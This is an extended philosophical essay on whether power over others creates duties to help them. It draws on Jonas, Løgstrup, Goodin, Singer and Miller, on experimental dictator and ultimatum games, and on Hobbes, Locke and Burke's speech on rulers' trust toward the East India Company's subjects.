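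Other critics see the theory failing at much the same point. Chacón Aguirre (2023), in *Rethinking Responsibility in a Planetary Age*, raises the old problem of deriving an "ought" from an "is", and adds that even if a newborn child plainly makes a claim on us, it is far from clear that every animate being does. Theis considers the metaphysical foundation the most problematic part of the theory. Chernilo finds something "rather naive, indeed troubling" in the direct appeal to nature.

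The newborn is Jonas's best evidence. He holds that a baby's mere breathing puts an obligation on the people around it, and that anyone who looks will know this. People can ignore the obligation, and some societies have required parents to abandon infants, but Jonas thinks it remains. He seems right about the baby. But if looking at a baby is what convinces someone, she doesn't need the first four steps of his argument, and anyone who doubts the obligation will probably doubt the fourth step even more.

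Jonas fits the trigger reading best, although some of his sentences fit the source reading. He writes that for human responsibility "the mere capacity is the sufficient condition", and he reverses the Kantian principle that we can because we ought, so that we now ought because we can and already do. But in the fifth step of his argument, the duty comes from the value of what is in danger. The sixth step adds power only to explain why the duty has fallen on human beings now and did not when they were too weak to threaten the rest of nature. His 1976 statement that power and peril "reveal a duty", quoted in Rosół (2020), *The Notion of Power in Hans Jonas’ Das Prinzip Verantwortung*, is also closer to the trigger reading, because what reveals a duty need not be what creates it.

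### Løgstrup on the life in our hands

The Danish philosopher and theologian Knud Ejler Løgstrup started from smaller matters than the survival of life on earth. In *The Ethical Demand* (1956), he argues that we never deal with another person without holding something of that person's life in our hands. It may be only a mood, which a careless remark can spoil, or the whole course of the person's life, as when an adult has charge of a child. As McMullin explains in *Trust in the World*, this gives rise to a demand that we use whatever power we have over others for their good and not our own.

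The demand is silent because it does not depend on anyone's asking. The injured man in the parable of the Good Samaritan says nothing and may expect nothing, yet the Samaritan still has to look after him. The demand is also one-sided. A woman who sits up all night with a sick neighbour does not acquire a right to a night of his time. Løgstrup argues that each person received her life as a gift and did not earn it, so nobody is in a position to treat care for others as a loan.

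The neighbour is under the same demand whenever some of her life is in his hands. He should then look after her because she needs it, not because he owes her for the night. This partly answers the objection that Løgstrup's view leaves a kind person at the mercy of a selfish one. The two can also agree on fair terms for sharing the work, as people ordinarily do. Løgstrup denies only that the care she owes him depends on those terms.

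Løgstrup's argument starts from the power that people have over each other, but that power does not by itself create the demand to use it for the other person's good. The power to raise or lower someone's spirits works equally well for cheering him up and for tormenting him. To explain why we should cheer him up, Løgstrup needs his further claim that life is a good thing we have been given. Scholars disagree about whether that claim requires belief in a creator. If the claim is true, it supplies the reason for the demand, and our power over the other person makes us subject to that demand.

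On Løgstrup's view, power is also too common to distinguish the powerful from everyone else. He writes that "our mutual relationships are always relationships of power" (quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his *Beyond the Ethical Demand*). A hamlet child who is rude to the dam manager has a little power over him too. On this view the demand applies to both of them, and the manager has more to do because much more of the child's life depends on him.

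### Goodin's vulnerability principle

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the political theorist Robert Goodin argues that a person acquires a special responsibility to protect others' interests to the extent that they are specially vulnerable to, or dependent on, her choices (quoted in *The Vulnerability Principle*). People usually think that they have special duties to their families, friends, clients and compatriots, and philosophers have often explained these duties by saying that people take them on voluntarily. Goodin thinks this explanation is wrong about the basis of the duties.

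Vulnerability in this sense always involves a threat and someone who can carry it out or prevent it. A villager is vulnerable to the company with respect to floods and to the village doctor with respect to appendicitis. The threat may be natural, and that person's failure to act can be enough to make it come true. Far more people are vulnerable to us than we have made promises to, so the principle greatly extends the range of our duties. *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities* (Goodin 1985) uses it to defend the welfare state.

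In one of Goodin's cases, discussed in *The Stranger Ethic*, a badly injured man tells the only person nearby to call an ambulance. She has never met him and has agreed to nothing, but she must make the call. He treats parents similarly. According to *Parental Responsibility*, he accepts that society decides which adults look after a child, but he thinks the duty itself comes from the child's vulnerability. On his account, even promises bind us because they lead someone to depend on us.

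Goodin's principle can require too much. Suppose a man stakes all his happiness on marrying a colleague. Her refusal might hurt him more than anything else anyone could do, so he is extremely vulnerable to her choice. She may owe him some tact, but not marriage. To explain why, Goodin has to say which interests give people a claim on others, and he cannot do that by appealing to vulnerability alone.

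The principle also seems to require too little of people who make promises. If a nephew promises to repay £5 to an uncle too rich to miss it, he should pay, even though the uncle will be no worse off if he doesn't. Goodin can reply that the uncle has an interest in being able to rely on people. But the uncle relies on this nephew for this £5 only because the nephew promised it, so the promise still explains most of the obligation.

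A third difficulty concerns people who become responsible for someone against their will. Suppose a kidnapper locks a nurse in a house with his sick father, who will die without her. If the father's vulnerability is enough to give her a duty, the kidnapper has created that duty by force, but if force cancels the duty, an innocent man may die for what his son did. The philosopher Lisa Tessman thinks that Goodin and Kittay both avoid such conflicts too easily by denying that coercion can produce genuine moral requirements. In her reply, Kittay grants that bad luck can put people in situations where they will fail morally whatever they do. Here, though, the duty to the father can be separated from the son's demand. Anyone in the house would have a duty not to let the father die, so the nurse has one too, but the kidnapper has gained no right to her work, and she may leave as soon as she can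 send for help.

Goodin's principle seems to fit the trigger reading, since people acquire the responsibility when others become vulnerable to them. But he also writes that the other person's need is only half of the explanation, and that "your special ability to help" imposes the duty "upon you in particular", which is closer to selection. Goodin (1988), in *What is so special about our fellow countrymen?*, later adopted the selection reading outright for many special duties, arguing that they are devices for assigning general ones. He argues that it works better for each state to look after its own citizens than for every state to look after everybody. Refugees have no state that will protect them, so the general duty to them remains with all the other states. Murakami (2025), in *ロバート・グッディンの功利主義的責任論*, connects the two parts of Goodin's work, his assignment of responsibilities and vulnerability.

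### Cases that separate the readings

*The Vulnerability Principle* describes a passenger who stops breathing during a flight. A nurse on board can resuscitate him and a philosopher cannot. The passenger's need is the same whichever of them is nearer, but the nurse has to act, while the philosopher has at most a duty to keep out of her way. Need alone therefore does not settle who must do what. This is a good reason to think that power matters, but it does not favour any of the three readings, because the duty falls on the nurse under all of them.

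Someone can have the same power over two people when only one of them needs help. A walker passes a pond where one child is drowning and another is strolling along the bank. She could easily pick up either child. She must pull the first out of the water but may leave the second alone. A defender of the source reading can reply that she owes the second child something too, such as not pushing him in, but everyone owes him that, including people nowhere near the pond.

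She also has complete power over an abandoned sandcastle on the beach. She could shore it up against the tide or kick it down, and she owes it nothing. Power over something produces no duty to it unless that thing can fare well or badly. The defender can accommodate this by saying that the duty comes from power over a being whose life matters. But then power is only one of two conditions, and we need to know which of them explains the duty.

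If a walker passed a child drowning in a pond and the child survived, he would complain that she had left him to drown. Her ability to reach him explains why he complains about her and not about somebody in the next county, but it does not explain what was so bad about being left in the pond. The view that power creates the obligation therefore seems to mistake a fact about who had the duty for the reason that anyone had it.

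The drowning child comes from Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), which uses the case to argue that people in rich countries should give far more to famine relief. Singer's principle is that if we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do so. On this principle, the reason to act is that the child's death would be bad, and the power to prevent it is only a condition of the obligation. Singer holds that the obligation does not depend on how near the child is. He also holds that it does not depend on how many other people could help, since nobody thinks the walker may ignore the child because others are ignoring him too.

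Someone who believes only in reciprocity can consistently deny that the walker must save a child who will never do anything for her, and no argument about power will refute that position. The selection reading assumes a general duty to aid and uses power only to determine who must act on it, so it will not persuade someone who rejects that duty.

### Several people who could help

When several people by the pond are able to help, that power no longer determines which of them must act. The political theorist David Miller discusses such cases in *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001) and *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007). He uses the term "remedial responsibility" for the duty to put a bad situation right. Someone can have this duty because she caused the harm, is to blame for it, benefited from it, belongs to the same community as the victim, or is able to help. Miller thinks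 we have to judge which of these connections is strongest in each case, rather than rank them in a fixed order, and that the ability to help is enough if it is the only connection anyone has.

The person best able to help may not be the one who should pay for the help. Suppose a careless cyclist who cannot swim has knocked the boy into the pond. The boy's uncle, sitting on a bench, can swim a little, and a stranger walking past swims every morning. With only two minutes to save the boy, the stranger should go in, even though the cyclist caused the trouble. Afterwards, the cyclist should pay for the stranger's ruined coat and the boy's taxi to hospital.

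Ability combines how much good someone could do with how much of a burden it would be for her. If the stranger has a weak heart and the uncle merely dislikes cold water, the uncle may be the better choice even though he is slower.

One complaint about Miller's theory is that it gives the connections no fixed weights, so anyone can argue that someone else's connection is stronger. The uncle points to the stranger, who points to the cyclist, while the boy sinks. Unlike the list of connections, the selection reading offers an answer. On that reading, all three had a duty to save the boy before anyone asked which of them should do it, so each remains responsible while the dispute is unsettled. Each must make sure that someone goes in, and must go in himself if nobody else does and he can do so safely.

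### Does the duty have a limit?

A duty that follows from ability seems to have no natural limit. Moser reports several versions of this objection to Jonas. Ludger Heidbrink thinks the concept of responsibility has become blurred and overstretched, and that we should use it only where values, norms and laws exist to hold people to account. Paul Ricoeur warns that unlimited responsibility would make action impossible. Robert Spaemann thinks it puts human beings in the place of God. He prefers the graded responsibility he finds in Thomas Aquinas. In Aquinas's example, a judge rightly tries to convict a criminal, and the criminal's wife rightly tries to save him. The judge is responsible for the community and the wife for her family, while God looks after the good of the whole.

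Suppose the dam company makes a profit of £1 million a year, and giving the hamlet a week of water would cost it £2,000 in lost electricity. That is 0.2 per cent of its profit, which hardly seems a reason to let the wells run dry. But if 300 hamlets were within reach of its canals, each needing the same help, helping all of them would cost £600,000, or 60 per cent of its profit.

The obvious remedy is to count the total sacrifice instead of judging each request separately. If the company need give up no more than a tenth of its profit, it can stop after fifty hamlets. But this limit seems less reasonable when people in a fifty-first hamlet ask for help, because they are just as thirsty and the water would still cost only £2,000.

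Another remedy is to limit each party to a fair share. If five companies could supply the 300 hamlets equally well, each would supply sixty. Singer considers a similar argument about famine relief, that nobody need give more than £5 if £5 from everyone would be enough. He replies that not everyone will give, so a person who gives only £5 knows that people will go without. His pond example supports this reply, at least in emergencies. If two adults find two children drowning and one adult walks off, the other may not rescue only one child on the ground that she has done her share.

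So there is probably no limit that is both comfortable and plausible, though most people accept that a person may keep some of her time and money for her own life. The objection is stronger against the source reading than against the selection reading. If every power creates its own duty, dividing the work does not reduce anyone's duties, because the judge still has power over the criminal's family after he has left them to someone else. Spaemann's arrangement makes sense if the duty is a general one, which can be divided, and if someone takes over when a person fails to do her part. Aquinas could leave that to God. Jonas thought we no longer could, and Goodin's treatment of refugees is one attempt to provide for it by human means.

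### Penalising people for being able to help

If duties go to whoever can perform them best, people who learn useful skills will have more to do than people who avoid learning them. The nurse on the flight would have to help because she spent years learning to resuscitate people, while the philosopher, who spent those years on something else, could watch a film. Similar worries arose at the United Nations in the dispute over whether companies' duties should grow with their capacity.

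Part of this complaint is about money and effort, and other people can make up for both. The airline can compensate the nurse for her time. If the company loses £2,000 by sending water to the hamlet, and four other nearby firms can afford to contribute, each of the five could pay £400. On the selection reading, the company is entitled to demand these contributions, because the other four had the same duty and it did their work for them. On the trigger reading, it can only hope they will be generous, because they have no sluice and so never had a duty.

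The philosopher may bear some blame too. If everyone has a duty to see that people in danger get help, it is reasonable to expect people to learn simple first aid, or at least to pay towards training those who do. He need not have become a nurse, since a career would take up much of his life, but a few hours' training is a small thing to ask of him.

Nobody can fully compensate the nurse for having to help. If the passenger dies, she may lie awake for a week while the philosopher sleeps. This is unfair to her in a way, but it doesn't justify letting the passenger die, who has the most to lose from a rule that excused her.

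### Getting out of the duty by giving up the power

Suppose the manager sees the drought coming and has the sluice welded shut on Monday, so that when the hamlet asks for water on Friday he can truthfully say that he has no way to send it. If his duty comes from his power, he seems to owe nothing once that power is gone. A theory with this result would reward people for making themselves unable to help just when others need them.

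The source reading can avoid this result if the duty already existed on Monday. A man who must repay a loan on Friday still owes it if he burns the money on Wednesday. Similarly, the manager had power over the hamlet when he ordered the welding, and destroying the sluice was a misuse of that power. This argument works if he could foresee the drought, but less well if he welded the sluice in a wet year simply because he did not want hamlets asking him for things.

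On the selection reading, the manager's general duty does not depend on the sluice. After the welding he must still do what he can, perhaps by paying for tankers. The welding was wrong because it made him unable to do a part that he was likely to have. On this reading, people may also give up power if someone else can act in their place, since nobody then loses the help they would have had. A village doctor may retire if she gives her patients time to find another, and the company may hand the sluice to a water board that will run it properly.

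It is harder to say what the company owes if it avoids such requests by never building the canal. On the trigger reading it owes nothing, because it never had the power. On the selection reading it may have some duty to help create a way to get water to dry valleys, but it shares that duty with everyone else and could meet it in many ways other than building the canal. The selection reading seems about right. A strong young man does nothing wrong by not becoming a lifeguard, but a seaside town probably does wrong if it could easily afford a lifeguard and deliberately hires none.

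Sometimes the duty requires giving up power. Jonas distinguishes power over nature from the technology that has escaped its users' control, and he calls for a further power to restrain that technology. In the passage Rosół quotes, he asks for "self-limitation" before nature imposes a limit by catastrophe. If the dam were unsafe and nobody could repair it, the company should empty it slowly and take it down, even though the hamlet would lose its only hope of water. The company would then have to help the hamlet some other way if it could, because the people there would still need water.

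### Control that keeps other people out

The selection reading best accounts for these cases. It explains why the nurse must act and the philosopher need not, why the cyclist should pay for the coat, and why the manager cannot escape his duty by using a welding torch. If it is correct, power by itself does not create the duty to help, and the company owes the hamlet what anyone else with a sluice would owe it.

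But the reading treats power only as the ability to help, and some power also prevents others from helping. Suppose a passing engineer could open the sluice in ten minutes and is willing to, but the company's guard turns him away, as the law allows. The company is then more like a woman who blocks the only jetty than like an ordinary bystander at the pond, who leaves everyone else free to jump in. The woman owes the child more than the other bystanders do, because she is the reason they cannot reach him. She should either let them through or go in herself.

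This gives the defender of the power view more than the mere causal proximity that Jeske wanted to exclude, but only where control is exclusive. The size of the power makes no difference. A smallholder who padlocks the only track to a spring would have this special duty to the people who need the water. A large company that owned one of twenty sluices, and left the other nineteen for anyone to open, would have only the general duty.

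## How people treat those who cannot retaliate

Even if the smallholder with the padlock owes his neighbours water, he may not provide it. Some defenders of mutual advantage say that only self-interest moves people reliably, so a rule that requires the strong to look after people who can do nothing for them will not last. Psychologists and economists have tested this claim by giving some people power over other people's money and observing what they do.

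The results are evidence about people's motives and the norms they accept, but they cannot settle what anyone owes, because people's motives do not determine their obligations. The results still matter to any defense of mutual advantage that appeals to human nature, because such a defense depends on describing it accurately.

### Reciprocity and social responsibility

The sociologist Alvin Gouldner argued in *The Norm of Reciprocity* (1960) that almost every society tells people to help, and not to injure, those who have helped them. He recognised that this norm could do little for children, old people or people with disabilities, and he expected moral codes to contain another norm for them.

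This kind of reciprocity can work without any threat. In *Deterrence-based trust in bargaining* (2016), Van Dijk, Makagonova and colleagues gave one player the choice of dividing 20 chips herself or having a partner divide 60. In some versions she could reject the partner's division, which halved both shares or wiped them out, and in another she had to accept it. The 84 Leiden students who played her part in the first experiment cared a great deal about being able to reject. In a second experiment, students who played the partner mostly treated her well whether or not she could punish them. However, she had trebled the chips by trusting him, so he may have been fair in return for her trust. He might have acted differently toward someone who had done nothing for him.

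In *Responsibility and Dependency* (1963), Leonard Berkowitz and Louise Daniels looked for a norm that would cover people who cannot retaliate. They called it the norm of social responsibility, under which people should help those who depend on them. In their experiment, students made paper boxes under a supervisor who might win a prize. The experimenters told some students that the supervisor's chances depended heavily on their output, and told others that their work made little difference. The students worked harder when the supervisor depended on them more, even if they thought he would not learn of their efforts until much later.

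The supervisor gave the orders, but the students had effective power over his prize. Berkowitz and Daniels varied how much power the students had and offered them no share in the prize, so hope of winning something cannot easily explain the difference. But the students may have wanted to please the experimenters, who had stressed how much the supervisor needed their work.

### Games that vary the recipient's power

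Later researchers mostly used games with money. In the ultimatum game, an allocator proposes how to divide a sum and a recipient accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. *An instrumental approach to deception in bargaining* (Koning, 2011) reports that allocators typically offer 30 to 40 per cent, that the most common offer is half, and that recipients often reject offers below 20 per cent. If both cared only about their own money, the recipient would accept a single chip out of 100, and the allocator would offer no more than that.

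In the dictator game, the recipient has to take whatever the allocator gives her and cannot retaliate. Allocators still typically give away between 20 and 30 per cent of the money, which is hard to explain if people act only from self-interest. But they give less than allocators do in the ultimatum game, where the recipient can reject the offer. This suggests that some of the generosity in the ultimatum game comes from fear of rejection.

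*Expectations and Fairness in a Modified Ultimatum Game* (Suleiman, 1996) connected the ultimatum and dictator games by multiplying both players' shares by a factor δ, between 0 and 1, when the recipient rejects the proposed division. If the allocator proposes to keep 80 chips and give the recipient 20, rejection leaves them with 80δ and 20δ chips. Rejection therefore leaves both with nothing when δ is 0, as in the ultimatum game, and changes nothing when δ is 1, as in the dictator game.

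| δ | What the recipient loses by rejecting | What her rejection costs the allocator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

A recipient who cared only about money would accept the 20 chips at every value of δ below 1, because she would always lose something by rejecting them. Standard game theory therefore predicts the same tiny offer however weak she is. Suleiman found instead that allocators offered less as δ rose.

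An allocator who offers nothing still gets 100δ chips even if the recipient is certain to reject, which is more than the 50 he would get from an equal split whenever δ is above one half. When δ is 0.9, he gets at least 90 chips by offering nothing, so if he offers more than 10, he must have some reason other than fear of losing money.

### Fair offers made out of fear

Van Dijk, De Cremer and Handgraaf (2004), in *Social value orientations and the strategic use of fairness in ultimatum bargaining*, suspected that this fear affects some people much more than others. They first asked 183 Leiden students to choose between ways of dividing points with a stranger, such as 500 each or 560 for themselves and 300 for the other person. From these choices, they classified 89 students as prosocial, for mostly choosing equal and large joint outcomes, and 71 as proself, for mostly choosing whatever gave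 them the most or put them furthest ahead. They could not classify the other 23. Each student then offered part of 100 chips to a recipient.

| | Average offer when rejection destroyed everything (δ = 0) | Average offer when rejection removed a tenth (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial students | 48.38 | 44.80 |
| Proself students | 45.78 | 31.72 |
| All students | 47.30 | 38.65 |

Only the proself students offered significantly less to the weaker recipient, and they did not expect her to be satisfied with the offer. On a scale from 1 to 7, they put her likely satisfaction at 3.15, compared with 5.13 among proself students whose recipient could destroy everything. Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that fear motivates fair offers mainly among proself people.

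This explains why their offers fell, but not why they still averaged 32 chips. Someone who offers 32 keeps 68 if the recipient accepts and about 61 if she rejects, but would keep at least 90 by offering nothing. The proself students' offers varied a good deal, so some may have offered almost nothing and others half. Some students may also have misjudged how much they would lose if the recipient rejected their offer. But even in this group, self-interest does not seem to account for everything that people gave.

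A recipient can also be weak because she does not know enough to object. In a classroom experiment at Maastricht with 108 students, van Dijk and colleagues made each chip worth 0.10 guilders to the allocator but only 0.05 to the recipient. To divide the money equally, the allocator would have had to give her about 67 of the 100 chips. Proself students offered 58 chips on average when they believed she knew this, and 43 when they believed she did not. Prosocial students offered 59 and 56, a difference small enough to be due to chance. She could veto the offer in both cases, but her veto did little to protect her from proself allocators when she could not tell a bad offer from a good one. The hamlet would be in a similar position if nobody there knew the canal could bring them water.

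### Slight power and no power

Eric van Dijk and Riël Vermunt suggested in *Strategy and Fairness in Social Decision Making: Sometimes It Pays to Be Powerless* (2000) that people with no power at all do not always do worst, despite what these experiments might suggest. They asked participants how responsible they felt for sharing the money fairly. Dictators felt more responsible than people making offers in the ultimatum game, according to a review of this research in *Developing a sentence level fairness metric using word embeddings* (Izzidien, Fitz and colleagues, 2022).

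Handgraaf, van Dijk and colleagues (2008), in *Less power or powerless?*, then compared slight power with none. Allocators lowered their offers as the recipient lost power, but raised them again when she had none left. The researchers found that this was because allocators saw the situation differently once she was completely powerless, and began to feel responsible for her. While she could still do a little damage, they apparently treated her as someone to bargain with. If the dam company reacted the same way, it might offer less to a village that could delay its lorries for an hour than to a hamlet that could not delay them at all.

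The recipients in these experiments did not expect to gain from being powerless, and they preferred more power to less, especially when less meant none. They were wrong to prefer a little power to none, but probably right to prefer a lot of power to none, since typical offers in the ultimatum game are higher than typical gifts in the dictator game. So the finding is a poor argument for taking away the villagers' ability to block the road, unless that ability was already nearly useless.

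Klempt and Pull (2009), in *Generosity, Greed and Gambling*, found no such benefit from being powerless. They compared the ultimatum and dictator games with the yes-no game, in which the recipient accepts or rejects without seeing the offer. Proposers were more generous the more power the recipient had to veto the division. This does not quite contradict Handgraaf's result, because the two studies weakened the recipient in different ways. A recipient in the yes-no game can still destroy the whole sum but must decide without seeing the offer, whereas a recipient in the δ = 0.9 game sees the offer but can do almost nothing about it. People may be readier to exploit a recipient who can do little harm than one who cannot see the offer. Still, the finding that offers rise again when the recipient has no power is less secure than the finding that they fall as she becomes weaker.

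Other dictator experiments support the idea that a feeling of responsibility matters. Christoph Engel's *Dictator Games* (2011) combined 25 years of these experiments, with 20,813 individual observations. According to a summary by Izzidien and colleagues, giving rose most when the recipient was in need or seemed to deserve the money, apart from the effect of participants' age. In one experiment by Pablo Brañas-Garza, selfish choices almost disappeared when the instructions included the sentence "Note that he relies on you".

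That sentence only reminded the dictators that the recipient relied on them, which is true in every dictator game. Cynthia Cryder and George Loewenstein found that people were roughly three times as likely to give when they alone were responsible for a recipient as when several dictators might share the responsibility. Other researchers have found that people prefer to delegate the decision to an agent when they can, and that recipients then get much less. These results suggest that many people accept a norm of looking after those who depend on them, but follow it less when they can think of it as somebody else's job.

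### When the powerful can take

In the standard dictator game, a dictator's least generous option is to give nothing. John List, in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007), and Nicholas Bardsley, in *Dictator Game Giving* (2008), found that dictators gave less when they could also take money from the recipient.

This is hard to explain if the gifts come simply from concern for the recipient. Suppose a dictator would rather give £1 than nothing because she cares how much each of them ends up with. Allowing her to take £1 does not change what either of them gets if she gives £1 or gives nothing, so she should still prefer to give. If she now gives nothing, she was probably responding partly to how decent each choice looked in the situation. Giving nothing looks mean when it is the least generous choice available, but fairly restrained when she could have taken the other person's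 money. Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann later reanalysed Engel's data and, as Izzidien and colleagues report, reproduced his results except for the effect of this option to take.

The version with taking is also closer to most real power. Because the company controls the water, it can do more than withhold help from the hamlet. It could threaten to keep the sluice shut until the farmers sold their land cheaply. If its managers compared themselves with a company that had done this, they might feel virtuous about doing nothing. The standard game probably makes powerful people look kinder than they would be with a full range of choices.

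How much dictators give also depends on where the money came from. In *Influences of a Luck Game on Offers in Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, dictators gave away about 27 per cent of an ordinary budget, but about 37 per cent after good luck had doubled it. People tend to keep more when they feel they have earned the money. In most experiments, the dictator gets the money for nothing, whereas the company's owners would say they had paid for the dam.

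People may also change their minds about what is fair when they gain power. Lois and Riedl (2022), in *Interplay between different forms of power and meritocratic considerations shapes fairness perceptions*, used modified ultimatum games to vary how much say people had over the result and how much they would get if no agreement was reached. People with more of either took more for themselves and had more self-serving views of fairness. If power affects people's sense of fairness in this way, it is risky to let the strong decide for themselves what a fair return would be.

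In *Power, distress, and compassion* (Van Kleef and colleagues, 2008), people told each other face to face about experiences that had made them suffer. Listeners with a higher sense of power felt less distress and less compassion. This is a reason not to trust compassion to grow as fast as power does, but it does not show that a powerful person will neglect someone who depends on him. Feeling powerful in general is different from knowing that a particular person relies on you, and he might also help without feeling much.

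In *Power and Fairness in a Generalized Ultimatum Game*, Ciampaglia, Lozano and Helbing (2014) separated how people bargain from how generous they are. Pairs of students in Zurich had to agree online how to share 300 simple additions, knowing that they would have to do 600 if the responder rejected the proposal. In one version the responder was weak. If she rejected a proposal that gave her 270 additions and the proposer 30, she had to do 330 and he had to do 270. The experimenters could not identify anyone, so participants had little reason to worry about their reputations.

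In the 98 games that pairs completed, proposers made very one-sided offers more often when the responder was weak than when they were weak themselves. But the balance of power did not change how much participants chose to give to the Red Cross, which helps people outside the bargain who could not retaliate at all. Only 246 of the 4,000 students invited visited the website, so the participants may have been unusually patient or public-spirited.

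People in a weak position also demand less for themselves. *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders*, a review of research on people who receive offers, reports that responders who thought their position was weak were more likely to accept unfair offers. A stronger party may therefore take their acceptance as proof that it treated them fairly, when they accepted only because they saw no point in refusing.

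Self-interest does not explain everything the strong do in these games either, at least when the sums are modest. In *Take It or Leave It*, Nelissen and colleagues (2009) changed the ultimatum game so that a responder could get more by rejecting an equal split than by accepting it. Many accepted anyway, and later experiments traced this to concern for what the proposer would receive. Self-interest may still be the only reliable motive, because a person who shares with a powerless stranger in one version of a game may share much less after a small change in the rules.

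## Rulers' duties: contract, trust and accountability

Unlike a player in the dictator game, who divides some money once, a ruler has power over the same people for years, often appoints the judges who would hear their complaints, and can make complaining dangerous. If a ruler could be bound only by a bargain, his subjects would need something he wanted and a way to withhold it. Political writers have long disagreed about whether rulers are party to any such bargain, and some who denied it still thought rulers had duties.

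### Hobbes's sovereign

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), imagines people living without a government and in fear of each other. They escape by a covenant in which each agrees with all the others to obey one man or one assembly. The sovereign promises them nothing in return, so he cannot break the covenant. Hobbes leaves him out of it because, if subjects could accuse him of breaking it, nobody would stand above both sides to judge the dispute, and they would end up fighting.

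This sovereign still has duties. In chapter 30, Hobbes says the sovereign is "trusted with the sovereign power" for the safety of the people, which means not only their survival but also the comforts they can earn by lawful work. The law of nature obliges the sovereign to pursue that end, and he must account for it to God "and to none but Him".

Hobbes illustrates the consequences with the biblical King David, who arranged for his soldier Uriah to die in battle because he wanted Uriah's wife. Hobbes says that David wronged God but did no injury to Uriah, who as a subject had authorised whatever his king did. David's duty concerned Uriah but was owed to God, so on this view a sovereign can have strict duties while his victims have no complaint of their own.

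Hobbes's theory includes an exchange, since subjects must obey for as long as the sovereign can protect them, and no longer. If an invading army takes a town and the sovereign cannot win it back, the townspeople may submit to the invader. But this exchange explains only why subjects must obey and when they may stop. It gives Uriah no claim against a king who can protect him but chooses not to.

### Locke's trust

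John Locke wanted subjects to have such a claim. In *The Second Treatise on Government* (1690), he starts from a natural condition in which "all the power and jurisdiction is reciprocal". He means that nobody has more authority over other people than they have over him, not that people exchange benefits.

Locke argued against Sir Robert Filmer, among others, who thought that kings had inherited their power from Adam. According to the textbook chapter *John Locke* (2010), Locke replied that citizens are not like children, and that even a father's authority ends when his children grow up. This reply is also an objection to Jonas's pairing of the parent with the statesman.

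Locke argues that a government gets its power from the people's consent and holds it in trust for them. The people owe obedience to a legislature only while it is "acting pursuant to their trust". Locke also accepts prerogative, the ruler's power to act for the public good without the law's support and sometimes against it, but only "while employed for the benefit of the community". If a government abuses the trust, the people may take the power back and give it to someone else.

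A trust differs from a contract in several ways. When a company contracts to supply a town with electricity, both sides promise something and both may seek terms that suit them. Suppose instead that the owner of a small reservoir leaves it to a lawyer to hold in trust for the children of a hamlet. The lawyer becomes its legal owner but must use it for the children, who have paid nothing and may not know about it. Some may not have been born yet.

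| | Contract with the town | Trust for the hamlet's children |
|---|---|---|
| What creates it | The two sides exchange promises | The engineer hands over the reservoir and the lawyer accepts it |
| What the protected party gives | Payment | Nothing |
| Whose interests the powerful party may pursue | Its own, within the terms | The children's, apart from any fee the trust allows |
| What happens if the protected party behaves badly | The company may be free to stop supplying | The lawyer's duty continues |
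| What happens if the powerful party behaves badly | The town can claim damages and may end the contract | A court can make the lawyer repay the children and appoint another trustee |

The lawyer's duty runs one way, but this does not show that her power creates it. She could have refused the reservoir, and she owes the children a duty partly because she accepted it on those terms. Locke's trust also begins with an act, the people's consent. A conqueror never received that trust, so Locke would say he has no right to rule. That helps people who can overthrow him, but people who cannot yet do so may also want to know whether he owes them anything while he rules.

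Some lawyers deny that trusts and contracts are very different. *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory* (Criddle and Fox-Decent, 2016) describes an economic theory, influential in American law, on which a fiduciary's duties are terms that the parties would have agreed to if they had discussed the matter. This is plausible when a client hires a stockbroker. It is much less plausible when a lawyer acts as trustee for children, because the children would have nothing to offer in the imagined bargain, and the lawyer would have no reason to give them good terms unless she already thought she should.

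### Burke and the East India Company

By 1783 the East India Company, a company of London merchants, ruled a large part of India without the consent of its people. It had begun as a trading monopoly under a royal charter and had since acquired an army and the right to collect taxes. Charles James Fox, then a government minister, proposed a bill to put the Company's affairs under commissioners whom Parliament would choose, and Edmund Burke, a member of the House of Commons, spoke for it.

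The Company's defenders appealed to its chartered rights. It held its powers under royal charters and Acts of Parliament, and had paid the public for them more than once. The defenders argued that if Parliament could take away what it had sold to the Company, no other chartered body would be safe. Their defence relied on commercial reciprocity, since the Company had made a bargain with the British state and wanted the state to keep it.

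Burke, in *Mr. Burke's Speech, on the 1st December 1783*, conceded almost all of this. He accepted that the Company had a lawful monopoly, £7 million a year in revenue, an army of 60,000 men, and control over the lives and fortunes of thirty million people. His argument was that these rights did not have the consequences that the Company claimed:

1. Magna Carta secures rights that people already have by nature, whereas the Company's charter creates a monopoly and a power over others.
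2. People are naturally equal, so political power over them, and any privilege that shuts them out, is artificial.
3. Those who hold such power or privilege ought to use it ultimately for the benefit of the people under it or excluded by it.
4. Power that someone must use for other people's benefit is a trust.
5. A trustee must account for what he does, and his trust ends if he departs substantially from its purpose.
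6. The Company received its power from Parliament, so it must account to Parliament.

Burke thought that abuse justified taking the Company's power away only if it affected something important and was great, habitual and incurable under the existing arrangements. He spent much of the speech arguing that the Company's abuses met all four conditions. As part of this, he set out to show that it had broken every treaty it had made in India.

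The Company's payments did not release it from its duties to the people it ruled, because it had paid Parliament instead of them. Burke said that Parliament had sold its authority but not its control, and that "We had not a right to make a market of our duties." Similarly, if a council sold the dam to its present owners, they could not answer villagers' complaints about floods by proving that they had paid for it.

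Burke also said that once someone had proved the abuse, "the contract is broken". That contract is a bargain between Parliament and the Company, and breaking it gives Parliament its power back. It does not protect Indian farmers, so only the trust explains why ruining them should count as a breach.

Burke said that across all the Company's territory there was "not a man who eats a mouthful of rice but by permission" of the Company. This is a very clear case of effective power, but his argument also depends on equality. Without the premise of equality, the Company could accept that millions of people ate by its permission and still see no reason why it owed them anything.

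This makes his argument different from one about rescue. In a rescue case, the question is whether someone who can swim must save a child, and she does not have to justify being able to swim. A ruler who taxes people and commands an army among them has to explain what entitles her to do so, because they are her equals. Burke thought that only their benefit could. On this view, a ruler's duties are a condition of being allowed to rule, and anyone who will not accept them should give up power. The argument also covers the smallholder who padlocks the only track to a spring, because Burke's second premise includes privileges that exclude others.

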